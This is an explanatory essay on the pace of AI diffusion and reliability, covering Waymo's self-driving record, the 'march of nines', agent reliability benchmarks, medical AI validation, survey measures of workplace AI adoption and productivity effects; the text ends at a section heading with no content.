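In an October 2025 conversation with Patel, Karpathy dated the first demonstrations of self-driving to 1986, when a vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads. In 1995 a later vehicle from the same university steered itself for 98% of a 2,850-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego. The researchers on board worked the accelerator and brakes, and steered for the remaining 50 or so miles.

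The American military's research agency, DARPA, then held three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004, none of the 15 starters got further than about seven miles along a 142-mile desert course. Five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005, and in 2007 six finished a 60-mile course through a mock town with other traffic. Google hired some of the leading competitors and started its own project, now called Waymo, in 2009. Around 2014, Karpathy had what he called a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of its cars, and thought the product was very close.

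Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, 34 years after the Carnegie Mellon demonstration and about six after Karpathy's ride. Some competitors gave up. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later. General Motors' Cruise started a commercial service in San Francisco in 2022 but pulled its cars off the streets after an accident in 2023 (Fortune, 2024). General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024.

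Growth has been much faster since the service started to work. Waymo provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 by March 2026, according to Oh, a journalist at Sherwood News. Figures that FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting site, collected in November 2026 show 4,488 Waymo vehicles in 15 cities, driving about 6 million miles a week without a human driver. Waymo still reported "over half a million" rides a week, so it is unlikely to reach the million a week it had hoped for by the end of the year.

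Even so, driverless cars are a tiny part of American traffic. Waymo drives 6 million miles a week, about one in every 10,000 that Americans drive. Using the California regulator's data, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles carried no passenger and so earned nothing. Karpathy told Patel that self-driving was "nowhere near done", because the cars were still uneconomical and remote staff helped them more than passengers might expect.

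Waymo has driven enough miles to measure its safety on city streets. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death. The 95% figure compares about 3 crashes with an expected 58, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain. The same kind of calculation as the rule of three puts the highest plausible rate of these serious crashes at about a seventh of the human rate.

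Safety is harder to demonstrate for deaths. Waymo has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock called for, but their figure applies only if nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and on that basis a single fatal crash raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The Waymo fleet can now drive the extra miles in about six months. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, but Waymo has 4,488 cars. However, no regulator would have allowed that many driverless cars onto the roads before a smaller fleet had shown that they were reasonably safe.

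The comparison with people includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver. Analysts also point out that the cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human crash rates Waymo uses exclude freeways, so they can't show how its cars compare with people there.

Waymo had trouble on freeways in 2026. It started offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, paused them the following May because its cars were driving into construction zones, and resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). During the pause, it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to correct the software. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, according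 to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway rides nationwide.

Self-driving cars have also kept mishandling rare situations on ordinary streets after attempts to fix the problem. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed school buses that were letting children on or off. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that federal investigators were looking into further violations in November 2026, most of which happened after the company said it had fixed the software. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia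 and Texas in May because its cars were driving into flooded streets. A fleet that drives 6 million miles a week often encounters floods and closed lanes that an individual driver rarely sees.

Restrictions like these make the product worse even where it works. In October 2026, reporters for KSAT, a San Antonio television station, took a Waymo to the airport for *Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?* (2026). The ride cost about $24, the same as an Uber, but it took 31 minutes instead of the usual 15 or so because the Waymo did not use freeways in that city. Most of the people they interviewed said they would choose a car with a driver if it was faster and cost the same.

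Regulation has caused some of the delay in expanding the service. Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but it takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*. California's ban, however, followed repeated failures, and Waymo had stopped its freeway rides over the same problem six months earlier. For most of the time since 1986, the cars weren't good enough to drive alone. Self-driving is therefore better evidence that products take a long time to become reliable than that institutions are slow to accept them.

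### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022 and described it to Patel as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. He claimed that each further nine takes the same amount of work, and estimated that his team got through two or three nines in those five years.

Each additional nine of reliability removes a tenth as many failures as the one before. Going from 90% to 99% removes 90 failures per thousand attempts, and going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine. If each step takes two years, a developer will seem to make rapid progress and then stall, although the work continues at the same pace.

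According to Waymo's early reports to the California authorities, its test drivers took over from the software once every 1,244 miles in the first reporting period, which ended in November 2015, and once every 29,945 miles in 2020. This 24-fold improvement, or about 1.4 nines in five years, is consistent with slow, steady progress, though at a lower rate than Karpathy remembered from Tesla. The figures are imprecise because each company decided which takeovers to report and where to test.

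Karpathy's experience with cars contributed to his forecast, in the same conversation, that the industry was starting a "decade of agents" rather than a "year of agents". Willison noted that Karpathy used "agent" in a demanding sense, to mean something like an employee or intern one might hire. If agents were 90% reliable and needed to be 99.99% reliable, gaining the three extra nines would take about six years at Tesla's pace. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index scores 41.3%, still well short of the first nine (90%), although human freelancers would not please every client either.

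Patel objected to the analogy. Developers of self-driving cars spent years teaching software to recognise its surroundings and respond sensibly to something unfamiliar, such as a person waving traffic down the road. He argued that language models already have much of this ability, so putting one to work in a new field might be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Another copy of a model also costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed that software is much easier to change and spread than anything physical, but doubted that models yet had such general abilities. He also argued that a mistake in important software can be as serious as a crash, for instance if it leaks millions of people's Social Security numbers.

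Nobody has measured how much work it takes to add each nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) to AI agents that do office work. It may well take less work than for self-driving cars, because developers can repeat a failed task thousands of times without endangering anyone. The amount may also vary from job to job, and many jobs don't need 99.99% reliability. For example, 97% accuracy may be enough for a company sorting its incoming email.

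Karpathy's own work changed within months of the forecast, faster than a decade of agents might suggest. In a January 2026 post on X, he wrote that he did about 80% of his programming by hand, with autocomplete, in November, and left about 80% to agents in December. He continued to check the results, warning that agents made subtle conceptual mistakes and advising programmers to watch them closely on any code they cared about. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him as feeling that he was becoming a bottleneck, since he still had to understand what was worth building and how to direct his agents.

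### More accurate, but only slightly more reliable

Most tests of agents report an average score, which doesn't show whether an agent is reliable enough to work unattended. An agent that scores 70% might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, in which case a firm could give it those tasks and keep the rest for its staff. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. In *What will be left for us to work on*, Narayanan called the second kind of agent "pretty useless" for deployment.

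Narayanan's group at Princeton set out to measure the difference. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defines twelve measures of them. The group tested 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent deals with an airline's customers, for instance by changing a booking or issuing a refund. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

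| Dimension | What it means | How the group tested it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent gets the same result each time | Ran every task five times | Low for all models |
| Robustness | The agent copes with changed conditions | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random | Good with faults and new formats, mixed with rewording |
| Predictability | The agent can tell when it has probably failed | Asked it how confident it was after each task | Confidence now matches average success better, but on GAIA agents have not become better at telling their successes from their failures |
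| Safety | The agent's failures do limited harm | Had a language model look for broken rules | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

For each task, the group measured the consistency of the outcome as

$$C = (2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half of the time scores 0. In Narayanan's example, the agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the others has an average of 1. The agent with a 70% chance on every task has an average of only 0.16.

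Accuracy rose steeply across the models, which came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose by only five or ten percentage points, according to *What will be left for us to work on*. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended.

The gap is real, but the score probably makes it look larger than it would to a firm. An agent that always fails scores 1 for consistency, so a better model that succeeds half the time scores lower on the same task. This may be partly why Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. They suggest instead that large models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. An agent also scores higher if it takes the same steps each time, which may matter to an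 auditor but won't matter to many customers. If accuracy continues to rise, outcomes must eventually become consistent. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time on each task scores 0.996.

The newest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study can't show whether the large improvements of late 2026 made agents more reliable. Liu and Han's programming tests included the later Claude Opus 5.5, and rerunning the same system changed some of the results. That is some evidence that inconsistency has persisted, at least on tasks near the limit of what the models can do.

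In the keynote, Narayanan said that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running unattended. A programming agent has the first two because a programmer checks its work. He also pointed out that people want different things from supervised and unattended agents. Someone who uses AI to improve a short story wants a range of ideas, while an insurer wants the same decision on the same claim every time. Developers might therefore make more progress by training separate models for unattended work, which he said the industry was not yet doing.

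### Sepsis and radiology

Medicine also has products that worked well until somebody tested them elsewhere. Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, developed a model to warn doctors that a patient was likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues checked its warnings against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

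Researchers in Michigan measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Random guessing would score 50%. Epic had reported 76 to 83%, but the Michigan figure was 63%. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight was correct, so staff had good reason to ignore them.

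Narayanan and Kapoor say the model failed partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors give antibiotics to patients they suspect have sepsis, so the model looked accurate in tests while flagging cases that doctors already suspected. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. One reason the original spread quickly is that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had not reviewed it. The case is therefore evidence that proving a product works takes effort, but not that unproven products always spread slowly.

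The best-known failed forecast about AI concerns radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals employ more radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes had offered a record number of places that year, and that the average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

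The software did improve. By then the FDA had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, according to Mousa, and Narayanan says radiologists adopt them enthusiastically. But most detect one or a few conditions, and they often do worse at hospitals that didn't supply their training data. Mousa also cites a study in which reading images took only 36% of radiologists' time, with much of the rest spent on patients, colleagues and supervision. If AI read every image instantly and nothing else changed, a radiologist could do at most about 1.6 times as much work. Demand can easily grow by that much, because doctors order more scans when scans become quicker and cheaper.

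Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, when he was thinking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Karpathy considers radiology a poor test of automation because the work is so varied. He would rather watch call centres, where staff do similar short tasks all day on a computer, but even there he expected AI to take about 80% of the calls at first and pass the rest to people.

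### Trials, regulators and liability

Narayanan's figure of 10 to 15 years for clinical trials is closer to the time a new drug takes to go from discovery to approval. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (2016), put the average time from the first test in people to approval at about eight years. Better AI can shorten only some of that. For example, a trial of whether a drug improves five-year survival has to follow patients for at least five years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign that the drug works.

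The rule of three applies to patients as well as cars. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, that side effect could still affect one in a thousand. But a trial can be quick if the events it counts are common. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their Covid-19 vaccine in July 2020 and received US authorisation that December. They enrolled more than 43,000 people during a pandemic and needed only 170 infections to show that the vaccine worked. So eight years is an average under ordinary conditions, and governments and companies can sometimes move much faster when they treat a product as urgent.

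Most medical AI doesn't go through such trials. The FDA clears most radiology products on evidence that they are similar to one already on the market. It asks for more evidence when software makes a diagnosis alone. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a specialist reviewing them. The developer had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, where it detected 87% of the cases that needed referral. Regulators can therefore approve unattended AI fairly quickly if the job is narrow and the developer can define success exactly. An agent that does whatever a doctor asks is much harder to test.

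Liability gives firms a reason to be cautious even where no regulator is involved. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a passenger the wrong rules for bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and made the airline pay about 800 Canadian dollars. An airline can afford many such mistakes, but a hospital that lets AI miss a tumour might have to pay millions. The developer of IDx-DR accepted liability for the product's diagnoses. Whether a developer will do this is a reasonable test of how far it trusts its product. Accepting liability also makes adoption easier for doctors, who otherwise bear the risk of software they can't inspect.

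### When a person checks the output

Many products avoid the wait for extra nines by having a person check the results. If an agent is right 90% of the time and a reviewer catches nine out of ten mistakes, 99% of the finished work is correct, a gain of one nine. Rabanser and colleagues say this is why programming assistants spread widely despite being unreliable. An agent that is right 90% of the time might still be useless to a firm that wanted it to work alone.

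Some uses of AI in medicine and law have spread fast with a professional checking the output. The Permanente Medical Group, a large Californian medical practice, introduced software that listens to appointments and drafts notes for the doctor to correct. Within little more than a year, over 7,000 physicians had used it in about 2.5 million appointments. Lawyers use AI to search documents and draft contracts, and they check the results because they are responsible for whatever they sign. AI can therefore spread quickly even in high-stakes professions while a person reviews its work, but removing the reviewer requires years of evidence that the software is reliable.

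Needing a person to review the output also limits how much time the software can save. The Permanente group estimated that its doctors saved nearly 16,000 hours, or a little over 20 seconds per appointment. People can also be poor reviewers, especially of work that usually looks right. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a document that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. They could have found the mistake in minutes by looking the cases up.

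It is better to check less where the software has proved reliable. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Kristina Lång and colleagues ran a trial with about 106,000 women. For half of them, AI sorted the scans so that two radiologists read the riskiest and one read the rest. Compared with the other half, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. But to learn whether the new method missed more of the cancers that matter, the researchers had to wait two years after each scan and count the tumours that had appeared. The trial started in 2021, and its method still requires at least one radiologist to read every scan.

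## How fast people and firms are taking up AI

Most people who use AI at work check the results themselves, so they haven't had to wait for it to become reliable enough to run unattended. How widespread AI use appears depends on the measure. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. Yet fewer than 10% of people use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, for work every day, according to an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reported in Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026).

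### Four ways to count

An insurer that buys chatbot subscriptions for its claims department gives its staff access to AI. Most surveys count an adjuster who tries the chatbot once as a user, but intensity of use depends on how often and how long adjusters work with it. AI becomes part of the insurer's production only when the insurer relies on it for work that customers pay for, such as settling claims.

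*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys of different groups. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asks senior executives about their firms. The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 firms every two weeks and gets about 20,000 replies. The third, the Real-Time Population Survey, is an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 in which workers answer for themselves. Bick, Blandin and Deming have used it to ask about generative AI every quarter since August 2024 (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). The polling company Gallup also asks workers how often they use AI.

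| Measure | Who answers | Latest US figure | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Executives | 78% of the workforce is at firms that use AI (November 2025) | Whether the firm uses AI |
| Any use | Workers | 45.2% use generative AI for work (second quarter of 2026) | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" |
| Intensity | Workers | 13% use AI daily (February 2026) | How often they use AI in their role, from "daily" to "never" |
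| Intensity | Workers | Generative AI saves 2.2% of all work hours (second quarter of 2026) | How many more hours they would have needed without it |
| Use anywhere in the business | Firms | 24.6% (early October 2026) | Whether they used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks |
| Use in production | Firms | Just under 10% (September 2025) | Whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks |

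In Gallup's survey, half of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 28% said they used it at least a few times a week and 13% daily, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026).

In late 2025 the executives' answers implied that 78% of the workforce was at firms that used AI, while the Census Bureau found that only 18% of firms did. Firm size explains part of this gap, although Allen considers it the main cause. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that the Bureau's figure rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees, which narrows the gap from 60 percentage points to 46. Much of the rest probably comes from differences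 in what people count as AI use. An executive may include a small trial, and Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel some pressure to report that they use AI.

In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its question about firms' AI use from production to any business function. The share of firms answering yes rose from just under 10% to about 17%. Manufacturers' rate rose by 159%, presumably because many of them used AI in the office but not on the factory floor. If the old and new series are joined, business use appears to nearly double in two months, mostly because the wording changed.

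Other evidence suggests that few firms have built AI into production. Among firms that used AI around the end of 2025, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small firms. It found that 86% of the firms used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The firms' owners had all been through a Goldman Sachs business programme, so they may be keener on new tools than most small-business owners.

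The Anthropic Economic Index uses records of what people do with AI instead of asking them. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) had Claude classify a million conversations from Anthropic's chat service and also examined traffic from firms that connect Claude to their own software. In 77% of the business uses, the aim was automation, meaning that Claude would complete a task rather than help a person with it, compared with about half of the chat conversations. The index covers only one company's customers, so it can't show what share of all firms use AI this way.

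### The apparent stall of late 2025

Several measures of AI use seemed to level off in the second half of 2025. A November article in Mint estimated from Census data that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and that it had dropped sharply at firms with more than 250 employees. Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues found that 37% of Americans used generative AI at work in September, down from 46% in June. Bick and colleagues found daily use at work almost unchanged, at 12.1% in August 2024 and 12.6% a year later. Ramp, a business payments company, reported that the share of firms paying for AI had levelled off after reaching 40% early in the year.

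The article in Mint offered several explanations. Trade wars and uncertain interest rates might have led firms to put off investment. Middle managers who feared for their jobs might have started AI projects to please their superiors and then quietly dropped them. AI might also have disappointed its buyers. In a poll of executives, 45% said the returns from their AI projects had fallen short of expectations, and only 10% said returns had exceeded them.

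Later figures give less reason to think that adoption stalled. The comparison of daily use starts in August 2024, which was an unusually high reading. That quarter, 33.3% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 31.0% in the next. Daily use rose by about a third between November 2024 and November 2025. The share using it at all rose by 3.4 points in the quarter to November 2025, the fastest increase since the survey began, while articles about a stall were appearing. Hartley's nine-point fall in three months looks more like a difference in who answered than a change in what people did.

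Growth in the intensity of use may still have paused, because daily use stayed at about 12% during that quarter. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the drop among large firms, from about 14% in mid-2025 to about 12% by September. The Bureau changed its question soon afterwards, so nobody can tell whether the old measure would have recovered.

Business use of AI grew faster as 2026 went on. In the Census results for the broader question, listed in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 19.5% in the 24 weeks to early May. It then rose more than twice as fast, to 24.6% in the next 22 weeks. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October. The share of businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI reached 55.9% in September.

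The faster growth coincided with much better agents, which fits Patel's view that missing abilities had been holding firms back. But it doesn't rule out Narayanan's view, because AI companies were also improving their products and spending heavily on engineers to install them, and firms had had another year to learn.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the Census Bureau changed its survey question on 19 October. The share of firms that said they did not know whether they used the technology then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share saying yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, but the share saying no fell much further. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the dip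 in the yes share is weak evidence that adoption stalled again.

### The comparison with the PC and the internet

Appel and colleagues write that AI differs from earlier technologies in "its unprecedented adoption speed". They point out that farm households got electricity over 30 years after cities did. The personal computer reached early adopters in 1981 but took another 20 years to reach most American homes. The internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that AI has spread faster than the PC.

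The comparison with the PC and the internet comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming, but their finding, based on surveys from 2024, was more limited. They found that overall use of generative AI had grown faster than use of the PC or the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product, but that use at work had grown only as fast as use of the PC.

AI use at work has since moved ahead of early PC use too. Esposito and Zhang report that 25% of employed Americans used a computer at work in 1984, three years after the IBM PC went on sale. Three years after ChatGPT's release, 40.7% used generative AI for their jobs, and 35.2% had done so in the previous week. By the second quarter of 2026, 61.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it for some purpose, according to the same survey's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

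Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that such figures show unusually fast diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they find it remarkable that people disagree as much about the speed of diffusion, which can be observed, as they do about the future. They argue that user counts largely reflect deployment. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users about two months after its release, far sooner than earlier products. They think this shows only that many people were curious about a free website.

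The chart could not have shown whether people would keep using ChatGPT, but people did keep using AI. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. Of the Americans who used generative AI for work in November 2025, 86% had used it in the previous week, so most were doing more than trying it out.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the comparison ignores the price of a PC, which made buying one a stronger sign that people valued it than opening a free chatbot is. But AI's low price is a real advantage, and a forecast of how fast AI will spread should account for it. Many firms are also now paying substantial amounts for AI. In a survey of executives described by Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, some American respondents expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026.

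Their objection about hours of use holds up best. In late 2024, generative AI assisted with only 1 to 5% of all work hours. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, another series from Bick and colleagues' survey, shows that the time workers reported saving rose from 1.4% of all work hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. That is rapid growth from a very low level. If the savings keep growing by half a percentage point a year, they will reach a tenth of all work hours in about 2041. If they keep growing by a third each year, they will get there in about 2031. Seven quarterly figures are too few to show which is more likely, so they are consistent with forecasts of both years and decades.

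Appel and colleagues disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor less than the phrase "unprecedented adoption speed" suggests. They also write that new technologies take time to spread because firms have to restructure their operations to get the most out of them. The two sides disagree mainly about how much early use reveals about how fast firms will restructure.

### Use in other countries

Surveys that cover many countries are even harder to reconcile. The OECD put generative AI use at 37% of individuals in its member countries in 2025, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). In its December 2026 outlook, the OECD reported that 60 to 75% of adults in most OECD and G20 countries used generative AI at least occasionally. The higher figures come from a survey of nearly 70,000 people that the OECD ran with Google and the polling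 company Ipsos. The difference may come partly from growth in use and partly from counting occasional users.

In OECD countries, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with 52% of firms with at least 250. The gap in AI use between large firms and those with fewer than 50 employees grew from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025.

AI has reached firms in some poorer countries very quickly. According to the World Bank, the share of formal Nigerian businesses using AI rose from less than 5% in 2022 to about 40% in 2025, as high as in the United States. In India the share was 23.4%, against 42.7% in the United States, and the gap was larger for advanced uses. The World Bank's American figure is about twice the Census Bureau's, so it is safer to compare countries within one survey than across two.

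Nigeria's use looks much lighter in Anthropic's records. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. A score of 1 means a country uses Claude as much as its working-age population would suggest. Israel scored 7, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Claude may be less popular than other chatbots in some countries, but the pattern resembles that of earlier technologies. Newer technologies reached poor countries sooner than older ones had, but people there still used them less heavily than people in rich countries did.

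### Work that AI could do but doesn't

Many firms that seem well suited to AI don't use it. In the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 39.7% of firms used AI in spring 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Small firms lower that figure, but even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, only 50 to 60% reported using AI in any business function in winter 2025–26.

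According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 65% of firms that used AI limited it to three or fewer kinds of task, with writing, analysing documents and searching for information the most common. What AI can do only partly predicts who uses it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Equitable Growth's summary of research by Bick and colleagues, concludes that understanding why some workers use AI and others don't may be just as important.

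People who don't use AI often say they don't need it. Only 14% of people aged 55 to 74 in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025. In that age group, 43% saw no need for it, 12% cited a lack of skills and 9% a lack of awareness. "No need" is hard to interpret, because a retired person may be right, but a bookkeeper who gives the same answer may not know what current models can do.

Smaller firms more often lack money, computing infrastructure or skilled staff. They also worry about the cost of introducing AI, the difficulty of connecting it to their existing systems, and uncertain legal and data-protection rules. Price seems to matter less once a firm has connected a model, since Appel and colleagues found that businesses using Claude through its software interface were not very sensitive to it. The researchers suspect that many firms first need to collect and organise the information a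 model requires for complex work. Better models could help with skills and integration, but they can't remove the legal uncertainty.

AI use also differs by rank within firms. In a survey by the software company Dayforce, cited in the Mint article, 87% of executives used AI on the job, compared with 57% of managers and 27% of employees. Executives decide whether to buy AI, but its effect on output depends mostly on managers and employees, who use it less. Training might narrow the gap. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 77% of small-business owners said they would benefit from more training and resources.

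### Effects on hours, productivity, jobs and pay

The 2.2% of work hours saved is the workers' own estimate. Those who use generative AI for work save an average of nearly two hours in a 40-hour week, by the same estimate. The overall share of hours saved hardly changed between the first and second quarters of 2026, although the share of workers using AI rose by almost two percentage points. New users may save less time than earlier ones, but one quarter of data is too little to establish that.

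If workers turned all the saved time into extra output, output per hour would be about 2% higher. Executives have reported much smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no impact on their firm's employment or productivity in the previous three years. Orrell reports that in a revised version of the study, the executives estimated on average that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That estimate may be too high, because *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that measured gains at American firms lagged behind those executives perceived.

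Workers may overestimate how much time they save, or spend the saved time on something less useful. Saving time on one task may also do little to raise a firm's output if other tasks hold up the work. And firms may produce less at first while they reorganise, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

National productivity figures do not yet show a clear effect from AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) groups American industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed industries, such as information and finance, but the trends in all the groups had been fairly steady over time. If AI were already having a large effect, one would expect the most exposed industries to be pulling further ahead.

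Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a broader review of investment, AI use, prices, jobs and productivity. They found that AI use was growing rapidly but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. They judged that AI's effect on national productivity was small so far and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably had causes older than generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, before the fastest growth in business use.

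The economist Alex Imas is more optimistic. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026), Imas argued that a large upward revision to the national data showed signs of gains from AI. The revision strengthens the case that productivity is growing faster, but it doesn't identify the cause. The comparison between industries is a better test of whether AI is responsible, and it had not shown a break by mid-2026. The OECD estimates that AI use to date could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, but says that realising this gain will take further investment.

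So far, AI has had a clearer effect on the economy through the money companies spend on building it. Carollo and colleagues found that data centres' demand for memory chips and other equipment had pushed up prices. These increases, along with higher software prices, which may partly reflect new AI features, raised overall inflation.

AI has not yet caused widespread job losses. Only 2% of firms in the Census survey said AI had led them to reduce employment, though reductions were more common among firms that used it in many business functions. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI is affecting young workers through slower hiring rather than layoffs, which a survey of job cuts would miss. Esposito and Zhang found no link between an industry's exposure to language models and the number of jobs it gained or lost up to early 2026. They note that their model of slow adoption predicts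 this result, but that the result would be the same if AI had no effect on employment.

There is less evidence about pay. Rinehart (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that faster work on individual tasks does not automatically lead to measurable changes in wages. The workers AI is most likely to replace are not the ones who gain most from using it, so average pay could hide losses for some and gains for others.

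The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, whereas employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5% over the same period.

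## Reorganising work around the new technology

A technology can be in wide use for years before it raises productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American firms had been buying computers on a large scale since the 1960s, but output per hour was growing more slowly than it had before 1973. Economists call this the Solow paradox.

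In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) responded to the observation that computers had not visibly raised productivity by noting that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. Edison had been selling power since 1882, but American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. In between, manufacturers had to work out what kind of factory suited electric power, and then build it.

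### From one steam engine to a motor for every machine

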